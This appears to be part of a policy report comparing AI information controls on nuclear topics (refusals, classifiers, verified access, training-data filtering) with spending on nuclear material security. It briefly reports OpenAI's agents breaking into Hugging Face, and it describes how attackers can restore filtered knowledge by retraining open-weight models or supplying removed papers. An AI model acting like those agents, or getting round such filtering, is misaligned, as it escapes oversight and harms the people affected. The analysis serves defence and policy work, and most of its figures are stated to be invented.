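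An arms control analyst with confidential sources might object to a stranger reading flagged conversations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings. Much of that monitoring is meant to catch the models' own unsafe actions, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It therefore doesn't show that anyone is looking for nuclear requests.

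### Verified access

The strongest recent precedent for verified access is in cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the company's highest danger level for cyber attacks. OpenAI made the model harder to use for harmful hacking, and one of its vice presidents warned that the extra measures may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

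Two months later OpenAI released a more specialised model to some of the people those measures might obstruct. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, a tier for authorised security work, and all approved customers were due to get it within weeks. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla had begun releasing fixes.

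Biology has similar schemes, including one that Anthropic uses to adjust its limits for life scientists. No developer appears to have announced one for nuclear engineering, medical physics or safeguards work. The nearest equivalents are developers' agreements with the US weapons laboratories.

The cyber precedent applies only to part of nuclear work. When a security researcher finds a software flaw, the maker can fix it, so giving trustworthy researchers help that could be misused improves security. Similarly, a nuclear operator can use a model to find a gap in a site's defences and then close it. But weaponization knowledge doesn't expose a flaw that anyone can fix. A nuclear scheme should therefore start with operators, fuel engineers and inspectors, and could exclude device design.

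Whether ordinary users would bother to apply for verification depends on how often models wrongly refuse them. On the earlier invented figures, an engineer who asked 500 questions a year and was wrongly refused 4.3 per cent of the time would lose about 3.6 hours a year, worth $360. At a refusal rate of 0.1 per cent, the engineer would lose about five minutes. An afternoon of paperwork would be worthwhile at the higher rate but not at the lower one, where the developer could leave its limits as they are.

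Checking identities would also help developers follow the US Part 810 rules on sharing nuclear technology, which depend on where the recipient is. But a developer that checked could no longer claim not to know whom it was helping. If the Department of Energy decided that a model's answers count as assistance, a developer that had verified that a user was a French enrichment engineer might need specific permission to help him.

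### Removing material from training data

The protections so far leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to control its use. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could keep the knowledge out. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and removed documents related to biological weapons from some of the training data.

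The filter worked in two stages. A program flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, and a small AI model then judged whether each one was about dangerous biology. The judging used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version, used for comparison, discarded every flagged document.

The strict filter removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main training stage and 9.4 per cent from a shorter final stage. The two-stage filter removed only 5 per cent from the final stage, so its second check cleared nearly half the documents that the word list had caught. A nuclear word list would probably also catch many documents that a second check would clear.

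O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the kind of material that had been removed, as someone with a copy of an open-weight model could do. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times the resistance of models that had learned the material and were given protections afterwards. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

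A filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool. Adding another protection helped, but no defense tested in the study withstood an attacker who combined retraining with supplied documents. The study also used small models and covered only biology.

Later work has tried to improve the trade-off. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical knowledge and also suppressed it during training. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much retraining as one trained only with filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing dangerous passages instead of whole documents, because harmless documents often contain a few unwanted lines. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps the dangerous text but trains the model to associate it with a special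 marker that is missing in normal use. The model can then refuse a dangerous question and still answer a closely related harmless one. The knowledge stays in the weights, though, so this is presumably weaker protection for a model that anyone can download.

No one appears to have published a nuclear version of these experiments, and there are reasons to expect worse results. A nuclear filter has to leave in the physics that students and reactor engineers need, and a capable enough model might work out some of the missing material from it, as Dobson and Selden did in the Nth Country Experiment. An attacker could also find the removed public papers in libraries and paste them into the conversation.

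Filtering is also hard for outsiders to see. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments or companies could use filtering methods to suppress facts and viewpoints. A developer that removed too much about nuclear weapons could leave its model without knowledge of arms control disputes, and users might never learn that filtering was the cause.

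### How developers rank nuclear risk

OpenAI tracks nuclear risk less closely than it used to. An early version of its Preparedness Framework tracked nuclear threats together with chemical, biological and radiological ones. In April 2025 the company kept chemistry and biology in its tracked categories and moved nuclear and radiological threats to its research categories.

Under its 2025 rules, OpenAI tracks a danger if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to lead to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be harm that people could not already cause with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

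A nuclear explosion in a city clearly meets the criteria for severity and irreversibility. OpenAI doesn't say which criteria nuclear risk fails. It cites classified expertise and physical barriers as reasons, and these bear on whether the danger is plausible and new. The need for access to secrets bears on whether OpenAI can measure the danger.

When a danger is hard to measure, a company can reasonably decline to promise tests it can't run, but the difficulty is a poor reason to worry less about the danger. The change also affected OpenAI's testing more than its refusals, since the company said it would still train its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons and check that they do. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an otherwise critical review, accepts the change because biological weapons are by far the biggest threat of the four.

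OpenAI does not seem to have reversed the decision. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), repeats the same reasons. In August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but no new version appears to be public. According to the OECD's AI-generated summary *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI also dissolved its catastrophic-risk team that month and gave the team's work to other groups.

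Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In 2025 it turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (quoted in O'Brien et al.). Its 2026 system cards use thresholds named only for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic now seems to handle nuclear risk outside those thresholds, relying on its usage policy, the classifier and whatever testing the government still does.

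Google groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one danger level. Meta's 2025 framework had thresholds for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for nuclear weapons. xAI told Grok 4 to refuse nuclear weapons requests but did not test what the model could do in that area.

The companies broadly agree that biology deserves more attention than nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum gives the usual reason, which is that nuclear material and sites are already protected by stronger physical barriers and more mature security systems than exist in biology or cybersecurity. This supports spending less on testing models for nuclear risks, but it supports dropping those tests only if the companies are also confident that models can't weaken the barriers, for example by helping a state enrich uranium.

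### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act treats nuclear risk more seriously than some companies' thresholds do. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model's expert-level help in creating a nuclear weapon contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The act excludes information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

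That exception fits the argument that developers gain little by refusing to provide information that is already in textbooks. How the exception applies to an answer assembled from many sources is less clear, since each fact is public but the combination may not be.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together as one of four areas to assess. OpenAI covers the same four areas in its governance framework but has no nuclear threshold. A company can apparently meet the documentation requirements while saying little about how much nuclear help would be too much.

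Neither set of rules specifies which nuclear questions a developer should refuse. California's much lower threshold could still matter for dirty bombs, because one that contaminated a few city blocks might cause a billion dollars in damage, far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### If one open-weight model answers everything

A capable open-weight model that answers any nuclear question would affect all of these choices, because it would then be reasonable to ask why other developers should keep refusing.

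One answer is that developers shouldn't restrict information that people can get from an open-weight model. A determined group would use that model, probably on its own computers where no one could monitor it, so refusals by other models would affect almost entirely honest users. This is already nearly true for textbook physics, since an open-weight model did best on the Los Alamos test of nuclear engineering questions.

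The other answer is that attackers don't all switch, and the free model may not be as good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading closed model would raise a group's chance of making a device work from 0.2 to 0.3, while the best open-weight model would raise it to 0.28. If the closed model refuses, four groups in five switch to the open one and the fifth does without. The average chance is then

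0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.264

The refusals have prevented 36 per cent of the increase. Once the open model catches up, they still prevent 20 per cent, but only because one group in five doesn't switch to it. If every group switched, the refusals would prevent nothing. Any group that has obtained fissile material is probably resourceful, so more than four in five may well switch.

Investigators have a chance to notice a careless plotter who uses a closed model, but not one who runs his own copy of an open model. Developers therefore have a reason to keep monitoring even where refusals are no longer useful. If a developer answered every question an open model could answer but still reviewed suspicious accounts, some plotters might stay on a service where they could be caught. This policy would make sense for ordinary nuclear science, but not for device design, where the closed model may give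 better help than an open one.

OpenAI's rules allow it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a model with highly dangerous abilities and no comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and say publicly what it is doing. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. This rule applies only to the categories OpenAI tracks, and OpenAI has published no equivalent for nuclear information.

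Open-weight developers could reduce the problem by filtering their training data, but the benefit depends on the least careful developer. If nine developers filtered out weaponization material and a tenth released an equally capable model without doing so, an attacker could use the tenth developer's model. Developers of closed models therefore have the most reason to keep refusing help that no open model can yet match, such as troubleshooting a failing centrifuge over several weeks.

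## Information controls compared with spending on material security

If fissile material is the binding barrier, securing it is an obvious place to put effort. Better locks work against a thief whatever software he uses, while a refusal prevents less once an open-weight model gives the same answer. It is harder to say how much each dollar spent on security would reduce the risk, and a developer that stopped refusing nuclear questions would not automatically free any money for it.

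### What material security buys

Guards are a large part of the cost of material security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), the NNSA received about $1.25 billion in fiscal 2026 for Defense Nuclear Security, which protects the agency's own sites. That is more than twice the budget of Global Material Security, which helps other sites in the United States and abroad protect nuclear and radioactive material.

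Guards who watch for outside attackers do little to stop theft or sabotage by employees. Insiders have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage, according to NTI (2026). The main defences against them are vetting staff and regularly measuring the stock of nuclear material. Careful measurement gives the operator a chance of noticing a theft before the material has gone far.

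Another approach is to reduce the amount of weapons-usable material that could be stolen. The NNSA helps research reactors and producers of medical isotopes switch from HEU to uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* counts 111 such facilities that had converted or shut down by the end of fiscal 2025, including all the major producers of molybdenum-99. The agency also removes HEU and plutonium from civilian sites abroad or makes the material harder to use. It plans to send mobile equipment to Norway to dilute the country's remaining HEU.

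The last line of defence is catching smugglers. The Department of Energy says most seizures happen in police operations away from official border crossings. Equipment for those operations typically costs a fifth as much as the large fixed detectors the NNSA used to install at crossings, so a smaller budget doesn't always mean worse detection.

### Stocks and security conditions

These programmes can reach only a small part of the world's fissile material. IPFM estimates that about 1,100 of the 1,240 tonnes of HEU are in weapons or available for them, and only about 4 tonnes are in countries without nuclear weapons. Those 4 tonnes still matter because a research reactor may be an easier target than a weapons store.

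Civilian plutonium is a larger problem. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) reports that Russia's civilian stock grew from 64.9 to 66.1 tonnes in a year, and that Britain held 140.9 tonnes, including 24.1 tonnes belonging to other countries. Efforts to dispose of plutonium from weapons programmes have stalled. The United States ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium in May 2025, and Russia formally left a joint disposal agreement that October. The Department of Energy has identified 19.7 tonnes of surplus plutonium that it could offer to American companies as reactor fuel. Doing so would probably mean more shipments and more places to guard.

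The newest Nuclear Security Index, which NTI (2026) published in September, found that security conditions had worsened sharply in the United States and Russia, which together hold 79 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *미·러 핵 안보 급격히 악화…북한·이란 최하위권* (2026), the United States fell ten points to 66 out of 100, the largest drop for any country in the Index's history, and Russia fell seven to 47. Among the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, North Korea came last with 25.

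NTI compiles these scores from public information about laws, commitments, stocks and political conditions. It doesn't test any guards, and the scores don't measure the chance of theft. The American score fell mainly because the NRC had lost some of its independence from the White House. The NRC oversees civilian sites, while most American fissile material belongs to the weapons complex, so the ten-point drop is weak evidence of how well that complex guards its plutonium.

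### The NNSA's nonproliferation budget

The table shows the six budget lines most closely related to material security, in millions of dollars. US fiscal years start in October, so fiscal 2027 has just begun.

| Budget line | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International nuclear security | 65 | 86 | 61 | −29% |
| Radiological security | 246 | 258 | 193 | −25% |
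| Smuggling detection | 181 | 181 | 136 | −25% |
| Reactor conversion and uranium supply | 143 | 143 | 118 | −18% |
| Removing material | 38 | 38 | 69 | +83% |
| Plutonium management | 147 | 147 | 79 | −46% |
| All six lines | 820 | 853 | 656 | −23% |
| Whole nonproliferation budget | 2,396 | 2,367 | 2,390 | +1% |

The total hardly changes, because the request adds $152 million for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, which includes the teams that would respond to a nuclear emergency. Money would therefore shift from protecting material towards responding if protection fails.

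The Department of Energy says the cuts to the first three lines, which make up Global Material Security, are mostly a matter of timing. Congress gave the programme more than the department had requested for 2026, and some of that money will pay for work in 2027. That may explain a lower budget in 2027, but the department plans to keep the budget below its 2026 level of $525 million for five years, with $423 million planned for 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* shows that the programme received $533 million in 2023.

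Some of the other changes matter less than they seem to. Much of the fall in plutonium management spending comes from moving a Los Alamos operation to the weapons programme. The reactor conversion budget also funds fuel production for new commercial reactors, so some of that money was never spent on security.

These are requests, and Congress may decide differently. Some members questioned the nonproliferation cuts at a hearing in April. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service report says the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would authorise $32.80 billion for the NNSA, about what the agency requested. An authorisation sets a limit on the money that a separate law provides.

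The removal programme has the clearest figures for cost and expected result. For $68.9 million in 2027, the NNSA expects to remove 15 kg of weapons-usable material from other countries or confirm its disposal. That is about $4.6 million per kilogram, but the true cost must be lower because the $68.9 million also covers the work in Norway, training exercises and new equipment for moving spent fuel.

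Fifteen kilograms is tiny compared with the 1,200 kg that Russia added to its civilian plutonium in a year, but how well the site is guarded matters more than the weight. In the earlier invented example of 100 sites, five of them poorly guarded, a thief who chose at random had a 0.00145 chance of success. Clearing one of the five weak sites would cut that chance by 6 per cent, to 0.00136, as long as the site held enough material for a bomb, while clearing a well-guarded site would hardly change it.

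### What information controls cost

Developers pay for some of the costs of information controls, and governments and users bear the rest.

| Cost | Who bears it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Developers | Anthropic advertised safety jobs in this area at pay in the middle to upper $200,000s |
| Computing | Developers | In one biology study, filtering took under 1 per cent of the computing used for training |
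| Government experts' time | Taxpayers | The NNSA's work on AI models falls under a $651 million request that mostly pays for other things |
| False refusals | Users | Measured rates for some models in biology and medicine, but apparently not for ordinary nuclear work |

None of these figures is the cost of running a nuclear classifier, which depends partly on how many false alarms people have to review. Suppose a developer handles 10 million nuclear conversations a year, the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, and a reviewer who costs $150 an hour spends five minutes on each false alarm. The reviews would take about 8,300 hours and cost $1.25 million a year. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent, they would cost $125,000.

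The NNSA's request is also relevant to whether anyone in government still tests AI models for nuclear risks. In it, the Department of Energy says it wants to "develop and retain experts" who can evaluate what the most advanced models know about nuclear and radiological weapons, but it doesn't say which companies' models they would examine.

### A break-even comparison

A programme that prevents theft and a classifier that hinders a group after a theft each lower one factor in the chain described earlier, so the same formula works for both:

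risk reduction per dollar = annual risk × proportional reduction ÷ annual cost

The annual risk of nuclear terrorism appears in both calculations, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. People who disagree about that risk can therefore still agree on which measure reduces it more per dollar.

Suppose that the NNSA's international nuclear security line, at $61 million a year, lowers the chance of a successful theft by 5 per cent. Suppose also that one developer's classifier costs $5 million a year in total, including reviewers, engineers, computing, government experts and users' lost time. To match the material programme per dollar, the classifier would have to lower the chance of making a device work by

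5% × 5 ÷ 61 = 0.41%

That means stopping about one in 240 of the groups that would otherwise have succeeded after stealing material. This is a small share, but the classifier can affect only groups that use this developer's model, get real help from it and don't find the same help elsewhere.

Suppose one group in ten would use the model, its help would raise their chance of making a device work from 0.2 to 0.22, and the developer would stop half of them before they got that help. The average chance across all groups then falls from 0.202 to 0.201, or by 0.5 per cent. On these assumptions, the classifier reduces risk slightly more than the same spending on material security. The next table shows the reduction in annual risk for each $1 million, in ten-millionths, when one assumption changes at a time. It assumes one attempt a year and a 0.001 chance of getting material.

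| Assumption changed | Material programme | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| The programme lowers the chance of theft by 1% | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| The programme lowers the chance of theft by 20% | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Only one group in 100 would use the model | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| The model would raise the chance from 0.2 to 0.3 | 1.7 | 10 |
| The classifier costs $50 million, mostly in false refusals | 1.7 | 0.2 |
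| Theft is ten times as likely | 17 | 20 |

All the inputs except the $61 million are invented, and a plausible change to any one of several reverses the result. The most important unknowns are how much a security programme lowers the chance of theft, how many capable groups would rely on a monitored model, and how much that model would help them. No one appears to have measured any of these, so a claim that either information controls or security spending is clearly better value depends on at least three guesses.

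The comparison also assumes that the effects of both measures last one year. That is roughly true of guards and classifiers, which stop working when funding stops, but removing material is permanent unless someone brings it back. If $68.9 million cleared one weak site and the benefit lasted 20 years, the programme would score about 35 on the table's scale, compared with 2 for the classifier. Among the options considered here, clearing poorly guarded sites therefore has the best case for more money, and it is the only one whose budget the NNSA wants to increase.

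Whether either measure is worth buying does depend on the annual risk. With Bunn's figure of $4 trillion for the harm, the $61 million programme pays for itself if the risk is above about 1 in 3,300 a year, and the classifier pays for itself above about 1 in 4,000. Neither quite pays for itself at the invented risk of 1 in 5,000, but both are worth far more than they cost at the risk in Bunn's example, which is about 3 per cent a year.

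### Whether the money could move

If Anthropic switched off its classifier, the NNSA would get none of the savings unless the company donated them or Congress taxed them. Even if all $5 million in the example reached the NNSA, it would replace less than 4 per cent of the $135 million cut from Global Material Security. Part of that $5 million is also the value of time students would have lost to refusals, which the NNSA couldn't spend on guards.

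Public money is easier to move, but material security competes for it mainly with nuclear weapons, not AI controls. The NNSA asked for $7.06 billion more for nuclear weapons in 2027, about 52 times the cut to Global Material Security. The agency's head, Williams (2026), told Congress that people are wrong to present nonproliferation as competing with deterrence. The two do share a purpose, since preventing terrorists from getting a bomb also protects the country, but they compete for budgets and equipment. For example, the Los Alamos operation that is leaving plutonium management will help make cores for new warheads.

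More money would also do little about some of the problems in the Index. It would not restore the NRC's independence or persuade Russia to resume cooperation. Other gaps are mostly missing rules. Of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, only 26 require staff to report suspicious behaviour and only 12 require yearly cybersecurity assessments, according to NTI. A government could introduce a reporting rule at very little cost. By contrast, an insider's sabotage of Belgium's Doel plant in 2014 did about €30 million of damage, and investigators spent seven years on the case without finding enough evidence to charge anyone.

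Information controls and material security are more likely to compete for experts' time than for money. Lackner and Kara point out that few people understand both nuclear security and advanced AI, so an expert who spends a month testing a chatbot may be hard to replace elsewhere. The conflict is smaller for weapon designers, because someone who can recognise a dangerous answer about a device can't necessarily improve a site's alarms. It is greater for specialists in theft and sabotage, whom developers and site operators both need. The Frontier Model Forum wants to develop tests that don't use classified information, which would let more people do some of the work.

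Political attention may matter most. Heads of state met at four nuclear security summits between 2010 and 2016, but NTI (2025) says the subject has since dropped to lower levels of government. Sam Nunn, the former US senator who helped found NTI, counted 52 countries with weapons-usable material in 1992 and 35 at the start of 2010. Nine more had eliminated their stocks by 2016, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 2*. The Arms Control Association's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* reports that only two have done so since.

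The summits also increased voluntary contributions to the international organisations that work on nuclear security, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2026). The slowdown after 2016 doesn't prove that attention was the cause, since the countries that were easiest to persuade had probably already acted. But the slowdown began years before chatbots became popular, so concern about AI can't have started it.

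That concern could still divert attention from material security in the future. A minister who has just announced tests of AI models may feel that she has dealt with nuclear terrorism. But the concern could also help material security. NTI uses the Hugging Face attack to argue for yearly cybersecurity assessments at nuclear sites, and the Vienna workshops got AI developers and nuclear security experts to discuss theft. There is too little evidence to say which effect is larger.

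### Paying for security or lending tools to it

Developers could also pay for material security themselves. Returning the international nuclear security budget line to its 2026 level would take $25 million, equal to about 90 salaries of $275,000, roughly what Anthropic advertised for its safety jobs. The NNSA already accepts contributions from friendly governments for projects overseas. A company might need a different legal route, or could support a non-profit instead, as the Forum did when it funded the Vienna workshops.

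A donation would do the most good where a specific project lacked only money, such as moving HEU out of a research reactor whose owner had already agreed. Otherwise Congress might reduce its own contribution by the same amount. A company might also cite its donation when regulators asked about its model. That would be a poor defence if the model helped people plan thefts, because thieves anywhere could use the model and the donation would protect only a few sites.

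Lending AI tools might suit developers better, since they know more about AI than about physical security. Lackner and Kara expect that advanced models could improve the security of nuclear material as well as threaten it. A model could look for gaps in a site's security plan or help officials with paperwork. The NNSA expects to carry out about 10,000 technical reviews of export licence applications in 2027, and it wants automated tools to speed up its handling of Part 810 cases.

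A thief would want a site's security plan, so an operator would need to run the model on its own secure computers, and the developer would have to limit that version to verified users. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $115 million from a 2025 law for the NNSA to speed up nuclear security work with AI. But that law put all its NNSA money into the weapons account, so a developer that offered its tools to the nonproliferation programmes would be helping the part of the agency that got none of it.

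### Cheap controls

A control can be worth having even if something else is better value, as long as the two don't compete for the same money or people. For example, few honest users ask AI models to check weapon designs, so suppose refusing these requests costs $100,000 a year in total. If an attack would cost $4 trillion, the refusals would pay for themselves by reducing the annual risk by 1 in 40 million, which is one part in 8,000 of the invented risk of 1 in 5,000 a year. Moving the $100,000 to material security would make sense only if someone could move it, and it would pay for removing about 22 grams of material at the NNSA's planned rate.

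This argument doesn't justify broad refusals, because they are expensive. The complete ban considered earlier would cost users about $167 million a year, more than the NNSA requested for securing nuclear sites abroad and removing material combined. A developer would also still need to check that a narrow refusal costs users little. If a model began to misclassify criticality-safety exercises as weapon designs, the cost would rise without any extra protection.
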